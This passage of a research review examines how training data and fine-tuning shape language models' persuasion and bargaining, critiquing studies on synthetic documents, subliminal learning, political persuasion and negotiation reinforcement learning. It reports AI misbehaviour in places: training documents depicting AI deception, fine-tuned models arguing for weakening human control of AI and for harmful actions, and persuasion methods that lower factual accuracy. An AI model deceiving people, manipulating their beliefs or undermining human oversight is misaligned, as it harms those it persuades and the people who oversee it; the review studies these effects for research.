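The amount of synthetic data need not be large, as Bordt and Pawelczyk found with synthetic mathematics problems. But a program can check the answers to those problems, whereas a synthetic negotiation may look skilful and still teach the model tactics that fail against real people. Researchers would therefore need to check the documents as well as the trained model.

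Researchers should also test other abilities, because a loss in those could hide a real gain in bargaining. In the study by Tice and colleagues, positive documents lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. When the documents were added throughout training, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%.

### Skill from the generating model

Synthetic documents reflect the habits of the model that wrote them. Suppose a strong model writes 50,000 negotiations and a weaker one learns to bargain from them. The weaker model may have learned from the structure of negotiation, which natural transcripts share, or it may have copied the stronger model's opening offers and well-timed concessions. Only the first explanation would suggest that natural transcripts could have taught the same skill.

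Kutasov and colleagues provide evidence that the quality of the writing can matter more than its subject. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write conversations in which users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, then rewrite each reply to fit the constitution more closely. Training on the rewritten conversations reduced misaligned behaviour to about 1%. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, although the conversations covered the same kinds of dilemmas.

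In another of their experiments, every training example showed an assistant refusing to misbehave. Ordinary examples reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Examples written with an extra instruction that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values reduced it to about 3%. A label such as "conversations showing good behaviour" would describe both sets but leave out most of what made the second effective.

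The best way to control for the generator is to have the same model write both sets of documents. Tice and colleagues did this. Their models made misaligned choices 9% of the time after training on positive documents and 51% of the time after training on negative ones, and the generators' general knowledge and writing style cannot easily explain that difference. Those factors could have affected the comparison with the unfiltered model, though, because it was trained on no synthetic text. Training on a neutral set of documents, in which the same generators wrote about AI systems without describing any difficult choice, would have shown how large that effect was.

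Even when the same model writes both sets of documents, it may write one set better than the other. A model trained to be harmless might write convincing accounts of honest behaviour but add warnings to its accounts of deception. One of the published negative documents presents the AI's deception as a lesson for safety researchers. If many of the negative documents do this, it could partly explain why that set had so little effect.

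For bargaining, researchers could repeat the experiment with several generators and measure how well each negotiates. If the trained models' gains closely tracked their generators' skill, imitation would be the more likely explanation. As a further check, researchers could use human transcripts with the same structure, although they would have much less control over the content.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

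Checking the content of synthetic documents may not reveal everything a model learns from them. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues worked and investigates why the effect occurs.

Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a student, which is the same model without the instruction, on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student in some cases says "cat" much more often than it did before fine-tuning, though a reader could not find the cause by looking through the numbers.

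Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect was weak when the added set was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on the prompt. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student named a wolf in about 50% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the fine-tuning, but in only 13% when the test had no system prompt, compared with a starting rate of 9%.

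These results make subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for the findings of Tice and colleagues, who trained all of their models' parameters and used other models to write the documents. It is a more plausible explanation when a model learns from text it wrote itself, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in some of Anthropic's experiments. The effect may also occur outside the conditions that Nief and colleagues identified, because Cloud and colleagues found strong effects when they fine-tuned OpenAI models through OpenAI's own service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method.

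The experiments with open models mainly concern simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, tree or band. A skill like bargaining involves many coordinated choices and might not transfer through training on number lists. Researchers could test this by having a skilled negotiating model write negotiations and unrelated text, then training separate copies of the original model on each. If the unrelated text also improved bargaining, the content of the negotiations could not fully explain the improvement.

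## Training models to persuade

Fine-tuning costs much less than pretraining, so researchers can train several versions of a model to persuade and test each on real people. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with 19 models and 707 political issues. Their three studies involved 42,357 individuals, some of whom are counted more than once in the total of 76,977 participants.

Participants, all UK adults, rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with a model instructed to argue for it. Effects are in points on this scale, relative to a control group. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

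### Model size and post-training

Larger models were more persuasive. Across 17 models with no special training in persuasion, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase added 1.83 points. Among models that developers had post-trained in their own ways, persuasiveness showed no clear trend with compute.

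Compute depends on both model size and the amount of training text, so these figures don't show which of the two matters. Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5-32B took about the same compute to train, but Llama had almost four times as much training text and Qwen had four times as many parameters. The format also seems to matter. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), which also held post-training constant, reports diminishing returns to size when people read a single message instead of having a conversation.

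Differences between versions of the same model could be larger than the effect of size. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Persuasiveness rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so matching that gap through scale would take about 160 times the compute. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to post-training, because the two versions are thought to be the same size. This is plausible, but OpenAI's training methods are secret, and further training on general text could also have contributed. The comparison can therefore identify a stage of training at most, and can't show which data in that stage made the difference.

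### Imitating conversations and selecting replies

Hackenburg and colleagues tested two post-training methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment.

The other method was to select replies with a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked the one to send. The researchers tested each Llama model with neither method, with each one alone, and with both. With neither, the models changed opinions by 7.3 points.

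| | Imitation | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Data | About 9,000 persuasive conversations | 56,283 conversations with measured opinion changes |
| Changes the Llama model's parameters | Yes | No |
| Added persuasive effect | 0.26 points (not significant) | 2.32 points |
| Change in the share of accurate claims | +4.89 points | −2.22 points |

Selection leaves the Llama models' parameters unchanged, so it can't give them new skills. The models generated every reply that participants read, so they could already produce the persuasive ones. Selection only made such replies appear more often, so it counts as elicitation.

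A negotiator's best result out of many attempts may owe a lot to a generous buyer. Lucky reactions could not inflate the result in this experiment, because the reward model chose each reply before the participant reacted to it and the experiment measured the average effect across all participants.

The size of the gain depends on how much the candidate replies differ. If their persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with actual persuasiveness, choosing the highest-scoring of 12 replies adds an average of:

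gain ≈ 1.63 × r × σ

Selection does little for a model whose replies are all much alike, because its σ is small. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason why selection added only 0.63 points to the 9.8-point baseline of models that developers had already post-trained.

The case for elicitation is stronger for single replies than for whole conversations. A model that writes one reply has a 1 in 12 chance of matching the best of a dozen. The average conversation has seven turns, and the chance of matching the best reply at every turn is 1 in 12⁷, or about 1 in 36 million. Picking the best reply at each turn therefore produced conversations that the Llama models would almost never have written on their own.

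Choosing the replies also required knowledge that the Llama models may have lacked. A model might write a persuasive reply without being able to tell that it is better than the other eleven candidates. In this experiment, that judgement came from GPT-4o's training and from data on thousands of people's reactions. Researchers could test how much of this judgement a Llama model already had by letting it score its own candidates without that data.

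In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that selection raised the smaller Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as large as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This is probably the source of the study's reported gain of up to 51% from post-training. If so, the largest gain credited to post-training came without changing the parameters of the model that talked to people.

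Imitation made the models' claims more accurate but had little or no effect on persuasion. One possible reason is that some conversations succeed because the participant is easy to persuade, so a model that imitates the most successful conversations also copies some ordinary arguments. A reward model that learns from a much wider range of outcomes can average out more of this luck.

### Facts, accuracy and the source of the skill

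Each model also received one of eight prompts, most of which described a strategy for persuasion. The most effective prompt, an instruction to provide facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some well-known techniques did worse than the basic prompt, including deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views.

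Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that prompts that led models to make more claims also made them more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point gain in persuasion. They conclude that packing a conversation with information is a key reason some models persuade better than others.

The number of claims explains the effect of the prompts better than it explains the effect of selection. Selection added an average of 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points that selection added. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as better-chosen claims or a clearer link between the claims and the participant's concerns.

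The methods that increased persuasion usually reduced accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had the prompt about facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The loss of accuracy is more likely to be a side effect of making so many claims than the reason people were persuaded. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive.

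These results affect how to interpret influence scores for persuasion, which can be higher for documents that taught a model facts than for those that taught it how to argue. If much of a model's persuasiveness comes from facts, the documents that taught it those facts are partly responsible. The ablation proposed earlier would not measure this contribution, because it gives every model the same facts.

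### Fine-tuning on written arguments

Dalmiere and colleagues found almost the opposite for imitation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in three stages and tested each version on people in the US, who read one text on each of ten political questions. The persuasive training data was a public Anthropic collection of short arguments, each rated for how much it had changed readers' opinions.

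| Source of the text | Participants | Average change of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy texts | 164 | 0.103 |
| The same, then trained on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| The same, then trained on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

Training on persuasive arguments increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations over the previous stage. The final stage, a form of preference tuning, added only 0.03. Its argument pairs came from the same collection as the persuasive arguments, so they may have added little new information. Hackenburg and colleagues' results from selection with a reward model show that information about which arguments work can be very useful when there is more of it.

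It is surprising that GPT-4 had no clear advantage over the neutral texts, because they were single sentences that stated the position without arguing for it, while GPT-4 was instructed to persuade and had personal information about each reader. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's advantage, calculated from the averages and standard deviations, runs from about −0.04 to 0.04, so even the top of the range is only a third of the fine-tuned model's advantage of 0.122. In contrast, a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues.

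Dalmiere and colleagues' supplementary analysis adds to the doubt. In it, GPT-4 has an advantage of 0.10 to 0.15 over neutral text whether readers' initial agreement was low, medium or high, which is hard to reconcile with equal averages. The researchers also did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publish a plan of the analysis before collecting the data.

### The missing control

The conspiracy stage made the model compliant. Every later version of the model had gone through that stage, so the experiment can't show whether the persuasive arguments would have produced the same gain without it.

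The stage of training on conspiracy websites may also have made the model worse at writing short persuasive cases, such as one for keeping the penny. Training on any clear, relevant text might then have repaired that damage, which would look like a gain in persuasion. Training on the persuasive arguments could also have made the model follow its instructions more reliably, which would change how often it tries to persuade rather than how well it does so.

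A control model would help to separate these explanations. It would start from the conspiracy-trained version and train for just as long on texts of the same length that explain the issues behind the same claims without taking a side. Suppose the texts it wrote then moved opinions by 0.150. In that case, 0.047 of the total gain of 0.075 would come from what any clear text on these subjects teaches, such as keeping to the point, and only 0.028 from the persuasive content. If the control model's texts still moved opinions by only 0.103, the persuasive content would explain the whole gain.

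This control would still differ from the persuasive model because it would take no side. For a stricter test, researchers could use the ratings in Anthropic's collection to train one model on the more effective arguments for each claim and another on the less effective ones. Both models would learn to write one-sided arguments about the same subjects, so a difference between them would have to come from whatever made some arguments more effective. The difference might be small, and detecting one of 0.028 would take nearly 1,300 readers per group.

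### Why the two studies disagree about imitation

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The p-value that Hackenburg and colleagues report for imitation implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.7 points. Even the top of that range would add less than a tenth to the baseline of 7.3. In the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, training on persuasive arguments more than doubled the model's advantage over neutral text, from 0.046 to 0.122. The experiments differed in at least four ways:

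| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 3.1 with 8 or 405 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, after the conspiracy stage |
| Persuasive data | About 9,000 whole conversations | Short written arguments, repeated ten times |
| Test | A conversation on one issue | One text on each of ten issues |
| Baseline for comparison | A model trained on 100,000 ordinary conversations | A model trained on conspiracy texts |

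The most important difference is probably the baseline. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of imitating persuasive examples against a model that had already learned to hold a normal conversation, and found almost no gain. Their baseline partly served as the control that Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment lacked. This suggests that a similar control would have reduced the gain in that experiment, though we can't tell by how much.

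The format of the test may matter too. In a conversation, a model can answer objections and keep adding facts, which may leave less to gain from a better style of argument. Evidence is mixed on whether conversation is more persuasive than a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues found that it clearly is, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. To separate the effects of data and format, researchers could fine-tune the conversation-trained Llama models on Anthropic's arguments and test them in both formats.

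### Persuading without instructions

Training on Anthropic's collection of arguments also changes how a model responds when nobody asks it to persuade. For *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang and colleagues removed 280 deliberately deceptive arguments from the collection and fine-tuned their Qwen model on the harmless ones that remained. They tested the model on simulated users who had just expressed doubt about a claim. Before fine-tuning, it tended to discuss both sides. When a user saw little difference between fresh and bottled juice, for example, it described fresh juice as more natural and bottled juice as more convenient. After fine-tuning, it argued firmly that fresh juice tasted better.

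The team also fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the answers of a stereotypically evil assistant. The table shows how often each version argued for three kinds of claim:

| Claim | Original model | After harmless arguments | After "evil" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful actions | 0% | 4% | 82% |

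The harmless arguments had a large effect on conspiracy theories and small effects on the other two kinds of claim. On controversial claims, the rate of attempts to persuade barely changed, from 78% to 77%. But the test only counts arguments in favour of a claim, so it misses cases where the model started to argue against one. The results also come from one model and one seed, and another language model judged what counted as an attempt.

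Comparing a trained model with the original isn't enough to identify what in the data caused a change. The "evil" answers were not a collection of persuasive arguments, but training on them increased attempts to persuade on all three kinds of claim (last column). Such an increase therefore doesn't require examples of persuasion, which can't be inferred from the rise from 23% to 59% alone.

Chang and colleagues also tried to increase persuasion without fine-tuning, by strengthening directions in the model's internal activity. They derived one direction from 36 pairs of responses, in which one response tried to persuade and the other did not. Strengthening it did not reliably produce more attempts to persuade. A direction can distinguish persuasive from neutral text without controlling whether the model persuades, which is a risk when using one as the observable in an influence function.

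Their results also suggest another explanation for the gain Dalmiere and colleagues found, since both teams used the same collection of arguments. The model may mainly have learned from the arguments to take one side. A one-sided text could easily persuade readers more than a balanced one, even if its arguments were no better.

### Reinforcement learning with a simulated listener

Unlike imitation, reinforcement learning doesn't require examples of good persuasion, only a way to score the result. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used another language model as the listener. They drew on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory about a sender who chooses what information to reveal to a rational listener. The listener knows the sender's motives and updates its beliefs accordingly, so revealing only part of the truth can work better than revealing all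 or none of it.

In their experiment, the listener chose one of seven positions on a claim, from strongly oppose (1) to strongly support (7). The reward was:

reward = score of the listener's position after the message − score expected without the message

If the expected score is 3 and the listener ends at 5, the reward is 2. The theory predicts which messages should earn high rewards, but the formula rewards any message that moves the listener, whether or not it contains well-chosen information.

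Cheng and You trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on about 2,700 examples from debate websites and other collections. The listener during training was always Llama 3.1 8B. They then tested the trained model on that listener and two others, with these average gains on the seven-point scale:

| Listener | One message, before training | One message, after | Three rounds, before training | Three rounds, after |
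|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.21 | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

These figures are for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm; a second algorithm gave similar results. The model improved against all three listeners, so it did not just learn to exploit the one it had trained with. After training, its three-round gain against Llama 3.1 8B was close to that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model (0.44) but far below that of DeepSeek-R1 (1.27).

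Differences between listeners were much larger than the effect of training. Even before training, one message from the small model moved Mistral by more than a point but hardly moved Llama. A skill that depends so much on the listener is hard to describe with one number, and people may respond differently from all three models.

In the study, 45 people read 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the simulated Llama listener and judged whether the listener's reactions were reasonable. Overall, they found that the listener changed its position in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This supports using a simulated listener, but it doesn't show that the trained model became better at persuading people, because none of the 45 acted as listeners. The trained model's messages may have exploited weaknesses that language models share, such as the tendency of model judges to overrate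 wrong answers that are worded persuasively.

Cheng and You argue that training taught the model principles of what information to reveal, because its messages became more informative and better calibrated. Training could also have drawn out abilities the model already had. To test this, researchers could have the untrained model write a dozen messages and send the one that a simulated listener finds most convincing. If this worked as well as the trained model, reinforcement learning would only have made existing abilities more reliable. If the trained model still did better, that would be evidence that it had learned something new, though more candidates might close the gap.

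### What fine-tuning can show about pretraining

With a suitable control, a fine-tuning experiment can show that certain examples are enough to make a particular pretrained model more persuasive. Like an experiment that adds synthetic documents, it can't show that the model originally learned the skill from similar text. The examples may also only have brought out an ability the model already had.

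A small gain is just as ambiguous. The persuasive conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues used may have added little because the Llama models had already learned most of what such conversations teach. Concluding that persuasive conversations don't matter would be the same mistake as concluding that a corpus doesn't matter because removing it has no effect, when a redundant corpus remains in the training data.

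Fine-tuning reveals more about pretraining when researchers apply the same fine-tuning to different starting models. The conversation-trained models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study come close to this design, since they all had the same post-training. Their differences in persuasiveness must therefore have arisen before that stage, but the models differed simultaneously in size, architecture, and the amount and content of their training text.

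Comparing checkpoints from a single pretraining run would remove most of these differences. Researchers could give the same persuasive fine-tuning to a series of OLMo 2 checkpoints and test each one with and without it. If the fine-tuning added nothing to the score at 300 billion tokens but several points at 2 trillion, the training in between would have supplied something that the persuasive examples depend on. This would show when an ablation has to begin and how long it has to run, but not which documents are responsible.

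## Training models to bargain

Bargaining is easier to train than persuasion because a program can score the outcome without measuring anyone's opinion. A negotiation environment is a program that gives each party private preferences, passes offers between them, and calculates what the final agreement is worth to each.

In Tabacof and Joglekar's environment, two parties negotiate a contract with 7 to 10 issues. Each party knows how much it cares about every issue, but not how much the other does. On some issues, such as price, they always want opposite things. On others, each has its own preferred option, which may also suit the other. In each turn, a party writes two or three sentences of ordinary language and takes a formal action that either changes the offer or accepts it, so the program can determine the agreed terms without interpreting the text. The talks fail if there is no agreement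 after 12 rounds.

### Trading concessions

Suppose a buyer and a seller have to agree only on when the buyer pays and when the seller delivers. For the seller, early payment is worth 0.8 and late delivery 0.2. For the buyer, early delivery is worth 0.8 and late payment 0.2. If they meet halfway on an issue, each party gets half of what that issue is worth to them.

| Agreement | Seller's utility | Buyer's utility | Joint welfare |
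|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Early payment, early delivery | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Early payment, delivery halfway | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Early payment, late delivery | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

If each party gives way on the issue it cares less about, both gain 0.3 in utility compared with meeting halfway on both issues. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. After that, the seller can gain only if the buyer loses. Delaying delivery to the halfway date gives the seller another 0.1 and takes 0.4 from the buyer. A reward based only on the seller's utility encourages both the logrolling and the delay.

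The same utility can also reflect good bargaining in one scenario and poor bargaining in another. In this example, 0.6 would be a poor result for the seller because both parties could have had 0.8. If both parties cared equally about the two issues, their utilities would always add up to 1, and a seller with 0.6 would have done better than the buyer. Hua and colleagues therefore compare each outcome in their games with several issues to a reference agreement for that scenario, and the reward rises most steeply around that reference.

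### Causes other than documents

Because there is no set of texts to remove, the equivalent of an ablation is to change the reward, the opponents or the scenarios and retrain the model.

Hua and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on six different games, one game per copy, and tested every copy on all six. Training on Craigslist, a game about the price of a second-hand item, raised the score on Marketplace, another price game, from 0.17 to 0.49. Training on Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. But training on Calendar, in which an assistant negotiates the time of a meeting, lowered the Craigslist score to 0.17 and the score on a game about job contracts from 0.48 to 0.31. So these games don't all build one general bargaining skill. The two copies trained on price games had also learned from example negotiations first, so some of the transfer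 between those games may come from the examples.

The researchers then trained single models on all six games in sequence, and the order mattered. An order based on the earlier results gave an average score of 0.627, while one that reversed its main principles gave 0.562. In the better sequence, the model scored 0.62 on Calendar after training on that game and 0.73 after training on the next, which was about dividing camping supplies. The camping game had raised the Calendar score by only 0.03 for a model with no previous Calendar training. These two scores, 0.62 and 0.73, come from a small validation set, but they suggest that a game's contribution depends on what the model has already learned. Averaging over every order, as the Shapley value does, would take 720 training sequences.

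### A missing ability or a badly tuned run

Tabacof and Joglekar trained sellers from four sizes of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models, using two OpenAI models as buyers. They then tested every seller in the same 1,152 negotiations against two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Each buyer negotiated nine kinds of deal, with 64 sets of private preferences for each kind. A failed negotiation scored −0.3.

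They first used the same learning rate for all four sizes. They then tripled it and trained for about half as many steps.

| Parameters | Score before training | After training, original rate | After training, tripled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.422 | 0.424 | 0.460 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | 0.453 | 0.518 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | 0.588 | 0.601 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | 0.620 | 0.623 |

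At the original rate, the gain rose from 0.001 for the smallest model to 0.078 for the largest. At the tripled rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.089, the largest gain of the four and almost four times its gain at the original rate. The results at the original rate are therefore not enough to conclude that small models lack something they need to learn to bargain.

The smallest model got its first result because training had hardly changed it, so that result was weak evidence about what the model could learn. The training logs record how far training moved each model's output probabilities from their starting point. At the original rate, this measure reached 0.009 for the smallest model and 0.049 for the largest. Tripling the rate raised the smallest model's figure to 0.047, and its score improved too.

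Tabacof and Joglekar trained each model only once at each rate, so their error bars reflect differences between scenarios, not between training runs. Variation between runs could matter, since the largest model's score rose from 0.564 to 0.620 in the second half of its run at the original rate. The largest model used 6 to 13 times as much compute per step as the smallest, and the two larger models have a different architecture. The results therefore don't establish how size affects how well a model learns to bargain.

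Comparing trained sellers with frontier models can also mislead. After training at the tripled rate, the 12-billion-parameter seller scored 0.601, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 (0.515) and GPT-5.6-Terra (0.504) as sellers. But it already matched both before any negotiation training, when it scored 0.525. Tabacof and Joglekar also didn't test a simple scripted seller, which would have shown how well a fixed strategy could score.

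### What the sellers learned

The two larger models mostly learned to claim more for themselves. At least 75% of their gain came from issues on which the parties want opposite things. At the original learning rate, the buyers' losses were about 90% as large as the sellers' gains, so joint welfare barely changed. This is like moving from the first row of the table to the last in the two-issue example, a change that gives the seller 0.5 more and the buyer 0.5 less. At the tripled rate, the buyers lost only about half as much as the sellers gained, and joint welfare rose. The learning rate may have affected what the sellers learned as well as how much, but with one run of each, this could be chance.

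Opening offers may explain the gains. After training at the tripled rate, the 12-billion-parameter seller proposed specific terms in its first message in 77% of negotiations, up from 2%. Those terms strongly favoured the seller, and agreements between language models tend to follow the opening offer. However, the 4.5-billion-parameter seller had the largest gain and proposed terms in its first message only 21% of the time. Giving trained and untrained sellers the same opening message would show how much the opening offer matters.

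### When a gain depends on the opponent

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model at ten times the original rate. Its average score rose by 0.050. The score rose by 0.112 when the buyer was GPT-5.6-Terra, but did not change clearly when the buyer was Claude Sonnet 5 (−0.012, within the margin of error).

Both training buyers were OpenAI models, so the seller may have learned tactics that work on that family. With only one test buyer from each company, the difference could also be specific to those two models. Training another seller against Claude models would show whether sellers gain an advantage against the model family they train with. Training also made the seller less flexible, and in failed negotiations it kept repeating the same refusal to concede. Its deal rate fell from 94% to 88%, and 92% of its messages to buyers contained stray fragments of code.

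Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also tested for this problem. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer against an untrained copy of the same model, then tested it against GPT-5.4 as the seller. The parties bargained over a single price, which leaves no room for logrolling. The reward for a purchase was:

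reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

For one bottle of cologne, the buyer had a budget of $56 and the seller a cost of $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and offered its whole budget on the next turn, a price that earns no reward. The trained buyer opened at $10 and settled at $30. Its reward was 0.79, the $26 it saved divided by the $32.76 between its budget and the seller's cost. Failing to agree earned a reward of 0, and offering more than the budget ended the talks with a reward of −1.

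Against GPT-5.4, the trained buyer's average reward was 0.408, compared with −0.274 before training and 0.182 when GPT-5.4 was the buyer. The trained buyer reached fewer deals than GPT-5.4 (75% compared with 91%) but got better prices. The paper also gives 0.408 as the buyer's share of the available gain in completed deals, but the two averages should differ when 25% of negotiations end without a deal. If 0.408 covers only completed deals, the average reward would be about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's.

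The untrained buyer exceeded its budget in 32.4% of negotiations with GPT-5.4, and the trained buyer never did. Since each violation scored −1, eliminating them accounts for about 0.32 of the 0.68 improvement. The prompt already included an instruction to stay within budget, so nearly half of the improvement is better described as following instructions than as bargaining skill.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that the buyer developed sophisticated persuasion. Late in training, its opening offers became more aggressive while the deal rate stayed near 90% and the conversations grew longer. But the buyer could have just learned how long the seller used in training would hold out. Researchers could test this by keeping the trained buyer's prices and replacing its arguments with neutral sentences.

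### Imitation followed by reinforcement learning

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in two stages. The models first learned to imitate negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had conducted with itself. They were then trained with reinforcement learning while negotiating against GPT-4.1, as both buyer and seller. The researchers measured the deal rate and the share of the surplus. The surplus is the gap between the most the buyer will pay and the least the seller will accept.

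Imitation raised the models' share of the surplus in completed deals by 15 to 40 percentage points, including against o3-mini, which was not an opponent in training. But it reduced the 14-billion-parameter seller's deal rate against GPT-4.1 from 97% to 49%. Reinforcement learning restored the deal rate to 99%, but the seller's share fell back to 40%, about where it had started.

When no price could suit both sides, the 8-billion-parameter seller accepted a loss in 4% of negotiations with o3-mini before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. Bergemann and colleagues attribute the increase after reinforcement learning to the reward, which gives no points for utility whether a model walks away or accepts a deal at a loss. The model therefore has little reason to refuse a bad deal.

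The reward explains these bad deals better than it explains the lost surplus. When a good deal was possible, the 14-billion-parameter seller earned at most about 0.34 per negotiation after imitation (no more than 68% of the surplus in 49% of negotiations) and about 0.40 after reinforcement learning, so the reward favoured closing more deals. It did not favour the change in the 8-billion-parameter buyer, which after imitation captured 41% of the surplus in 70% of negotiations with GPT-4.1, or about 0.28 on average. After reinforcement learning, the buyer's share was only 20%, so it would have earned less even if it had closed every deal. The reward also gave points for correct formatting and consistent offers, which might explain the loss, or the training may have worked badly. Bergemann and colleagues propose penalising deals made at a loss, but they haven't trained models with that reward.

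The contrast with the buyer that Liu and colleagues trained is hard to interpret, because the two experiments differed in several ways at once:

| | Liu and colleagues | Bergemann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training before reinforcement learning | No negotiation examples | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1 |
| Training opponent | Untrained copy of the buyer | GPT-4.1 |
| Reward for exceeding the model's own limit | Down to −1 | No points for utility |
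| Result of reinforcement learning | Much better prices | More deals in most tests, smaller share of the surplus |

### Teaching strategy or strengthening it

In these results, reinforcement learning may have taught the models new strategies, or it may have strengthened strategies they had already learned in pretraining. Tabacof and Joglekar favour the second explanation, arguing that reinforcement learning shifts probability between strategies a model already uses some of the time, and that larger models have more of these strategies. The gains at the original learning rate fit this account, but the gains at triple that rate did not rise steadily with model size.

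Hua and colleagues provide more direct evidence for strengthening. Reinforcement learning alone did not improve their model on the Craigslist game. They attribute this to the model rarely trying an extreme opening price. Reinforcement learning succeeded only after the model had imitated example negotiations. In four of the other games, it worked without examples.

However, Liu and colleagues trained a buyer that learned to make extreme opening offers without any examples, although it too had started by opening close to its budget. This may be because prices can change gradually. A buyer that usually opens at $50 will sometimes open at $45, and the reward makes that more common. The buyer then sometimes opens at $40, and so on. Each step strengthens something the model already does, but the original model might almost never have opened at $10, so the difference between teaching a habit like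 this and strengthening it is partly a matter of degree.

Models may learn logrolling less gradually, because it requires several steps to work together. Tabacof and Joglekar cite research showing that language models can infer the other party's preferences accurately but fail to turn them into trades. Qu describes a similar case, in which a model can perform each step but rarely produces a complete solution. Researchers could check for this before training by telling a seller what the buyer values and asking it to propose a trade. They could also check whether the untrained seller ever finds such trades by itself over many attempts. Scoring the trades it proposes, instead of the deals it gets, would avoid mistaking a buyer's generosity for the seller's skill.

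A stronger test would apply the same reinforcement learning to models with different pretraining data. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) did this for mathematics in *Echo Chamber*, pretraining models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch. The pretraining data included worked solutions in three recognisable formats, two using code and one using ordinary language. During reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, each model quickly settled on one format, usually the one in which it was already most accurate.

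When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of one kind of code solution in a small model's pretraining data, reinforcement learning made the model adopt that format instead of the other code format. The final model was also less accurate than the one pretrained on the original data, even though the two had used the formats in similar proportions before reinforcement learning. Model size also affected the format. On one pretraining mixture, the small model ended up using code and the large one ordinary language.

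This is causal evidence that pretraining data influences what reinforcement learning strengthens. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can also teach a model which strategies from its pretraining data to use for different types of problem, rather than strengthening only one. A negotiating model could improve in the same way, by learning when to hold firm and when to offer a trade, even if it already knew how to do both.

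Nobody appears to have run this experiment for bargaining. The studies described here all started from released models whose developers have not published the pretraining data. A direct test would pretrain one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with its negotiations replaced, then give both the same reinforcement learning. With invented scores, the two readings predict:

| Pretraining data | Before reinforcement learning | After, if it teaches strategy | After, if it strengthens existing strategy |
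|---|---|---|---|
| With negotiations | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Without negotiations | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

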